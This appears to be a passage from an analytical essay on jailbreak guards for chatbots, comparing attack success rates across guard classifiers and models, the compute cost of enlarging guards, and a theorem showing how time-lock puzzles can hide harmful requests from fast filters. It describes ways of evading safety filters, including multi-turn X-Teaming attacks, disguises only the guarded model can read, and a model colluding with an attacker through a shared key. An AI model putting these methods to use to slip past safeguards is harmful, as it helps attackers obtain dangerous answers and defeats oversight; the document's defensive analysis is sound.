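Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with the same guards protecting each model. Vicuna is larger but weaker here, because its safety training is less effective. The table gives average attack success over nine kinds of attack, for guards that read only the prompt.

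| Guard | Llama-3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 15.6% |

(The nine separate rates for Vicuna without a guard average 62.3 percent, so the published 64.9 may contain an error.)

Replacing Vicuna with Llama-3 cuts attack success from 64.9 to 23.7 percent. Keeping Vicuna and adding GuardReasoner cuts it to 15.6 percent, but adding Llama Guard instead cuts it only to 50.6 percent. Whether adding a guard helps more than replacing the guarded model therefore depends on the guard. Guard size does not explain these results. Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters, compared with Llama Guard's 7 billion, yet average attack success is lower with Prompt Guard on both models.

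GuardReasoner shrinks the gap between the two guarded models from about 41 percentage points to 2. This matches the formula, in which the guard's small miss rate multiplies the difference between the models. A developer with a strong guard therefore gains fewer percentage points from improving the guarded model, although the proportional gain may be just as large.

One attack, X-Teaming, accounts for most of the remaining attack success. It uses another language model to adapt a conversation to the whole system over several turns. Neither the choice of guard nor the choice of guarded model helped much against it, since it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against both models with every guard in the table. Excluding X-Teaming, GuardReasoner cuts average attack success from 15 to 4 percent on Llama-3 and from 58 to 6 percent on Vicuna.

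Several of the other attacks favor the guards. GCG and two similar methods adapted their prompts only to the guarded model, so the prompts were not designed to fool the guard. The guards also ran at different operating points, and Wang and colleagues list WildGuard and GuardReasoner among those with comparatively high false-positive rates. Part of these two guards' lead over Llama Guard may come from flagging more readily.

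### What a doubling costs

Suppose an 8B guard protects a 400B dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every token. By the 2N rule, the guarded model performs about 800 billion operations to read a token, and the guard performs about 16 billion.

| Change | Added operations per token | Increase relative to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Double the guard, to 16B | 16 billion | 2% |
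| Double the guarded model, to 800B | 800 billion | 100% |

Doubling the guarded model takes 50 times as much compute per token as doubling the guard. The same compute could instead enlarge the guard from 8B to 408B, which is between five and six doublings. If each doubling of the guard removed 10 percent of its misses, an invented figure, the larger guard would miss 45 percent fewer attacks. Doubling the guarded model would have to reduce its compliance by 45 percent to do as well.

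The difference is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. If a 400B model uses 20 billion parameters per token, it performs about 40 billion operations per token, and doubling the 8B guard adds operations equal to 40 percent of that. Probes and cascades increase the difference, because the large guard then reads only a fraction of the traffic.

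Enlarging the guard also takes less training compute, because a developer can usually fine-tune a larger guard from an existing model, whereas a larger guarded model needs new pretraining. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, as it did in Anthropic's five-size series, doubling the guarded model's parameters takes four times the pretraining compute.

Developers generally enlarge a chatbot to make it more capable, though, and any gain in resistance to jailbreaks is a by-product. In practice, they then have to decide whether to enlarge the guard too.

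### When the guarded model can read what the guard cannot

The main argument for enlarging the guard is that a capable guarded model can understand disguised text that a much weaker guard cannot. The guard can flag a request if it understands the disguise, and the attacker gets no useful answer if the guarded model doesn't understand it. The attacker therefore needs a disguise that only the guarded model understands, and enlarging only that model creates more such disguises. This may raise P(miss) for the attacks that the guarded model can understand, even if safety training lowers P(comply, given a miss).

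Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of this general kind against Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. Such attacks also impair the guarded model. The team measured this effect for two of them by having Claude Opus 4 answer the graduate-level science questions in GPQA under the same disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. Guessing would score about 25 percent because the questions have four options, so the model kept roughly 15 percent of its advantage over guessing in the first case and half in the second.

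This loss gives some protection that the formula leaves out, since an attack can succeed and still yield a poor answer. The loss shrinks as the guarded model improves. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models and found that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent. An attacker who gets past the guard therefore gets more useful answers from a more capable model.

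Some successful attacks don't depend on the gap in reading ability. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack optimized against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. It got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifier, and the guarded models lost less than 5 percent of their performance. The attack exploited the classifier's weaknesses without disguising the question from the guarded model. A larger guard might be harder to optimize against, but closing the gap would not by itself stop this kind of attack.

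Anthropic's exchange classifier and probes are partial answers to the gap, and neither requires a guard as large as the guarded model.

### A theorem about filters that are much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a mathematical result about the gap in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the guarded model and has no access to its internals. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a guarded model and a way of generating attacks such that the attacks produce harmful answers, but no filter of this kind can distinguish them from the harmless prompts.

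The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a fixed, long sequence of steps to solve. The standard example uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Cryptographers believe that there is no shortcut, even with many computers working in parallel. The puzzle's maker does have one, because knowing p and q allows the exponent 2^t to be replaced with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

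For example, if p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 55 and a solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, gets a remainder of 24, and computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small, but the maker's work stays short even when t is in the billions.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request:

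1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A language model that imitates harmless users writes a prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, and this one uses the attacker's digits as its source of randomness, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. The guarded model works backward from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

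A filter could detect the attack only by distinguishing the digits from truly random ones, which it cannot do in the time available. The harmless prompts need to be varied because the digits could not be hidden if there were only a few possible prompts.

The theorem shows that such guarded models can exist, but not that any current chatbot is one. The model in the proof has a special procedure for extracting and solving puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. They argue that an outside body imposing a filter needs one that works for every model, and that security flaws that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their argument is stronger for a regulator who cannot inspect a model than for a developer choosing a guard for its own model.

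Two further theorems in the 2025 version do not require the filter to be faster than the guarded model. If the guarded model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, no filter with a realistic amount of compute can detect the attacks. A larger guard would not help in these cases, but both require the guarded model to cooperate with the attacker.

A separate theorem limits output filters, even those that run longer than the guarded model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hidden and finding it would take far more computation than the filter can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They also note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize, which is closer to the case of a guard looking for plainly written weapons instructions.

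The 2026 version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, concludes that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the guarded model's and access to its internals. It notes that the largest Llama Guard has only about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. But the theorem rules out much faster filters only for some specially built models. It does not prove that a small filter must fail on an ordinary chatbot, or that a filter as large as the guarded model would be enough.

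The theorem is also of little use for judging the value of doubling a guard. In the proof, the guarded model can typically take t steps and the filter t^ε, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the guarded model could take a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a thousand steps, and a filter with two thousand would still be far from solving the puzzle.

Those steps must also run in sequence, so parameters that work in parallel do not help. By this measure, a small guard that reasons at length before its verdict could do better than a much larger one that answers immediately.
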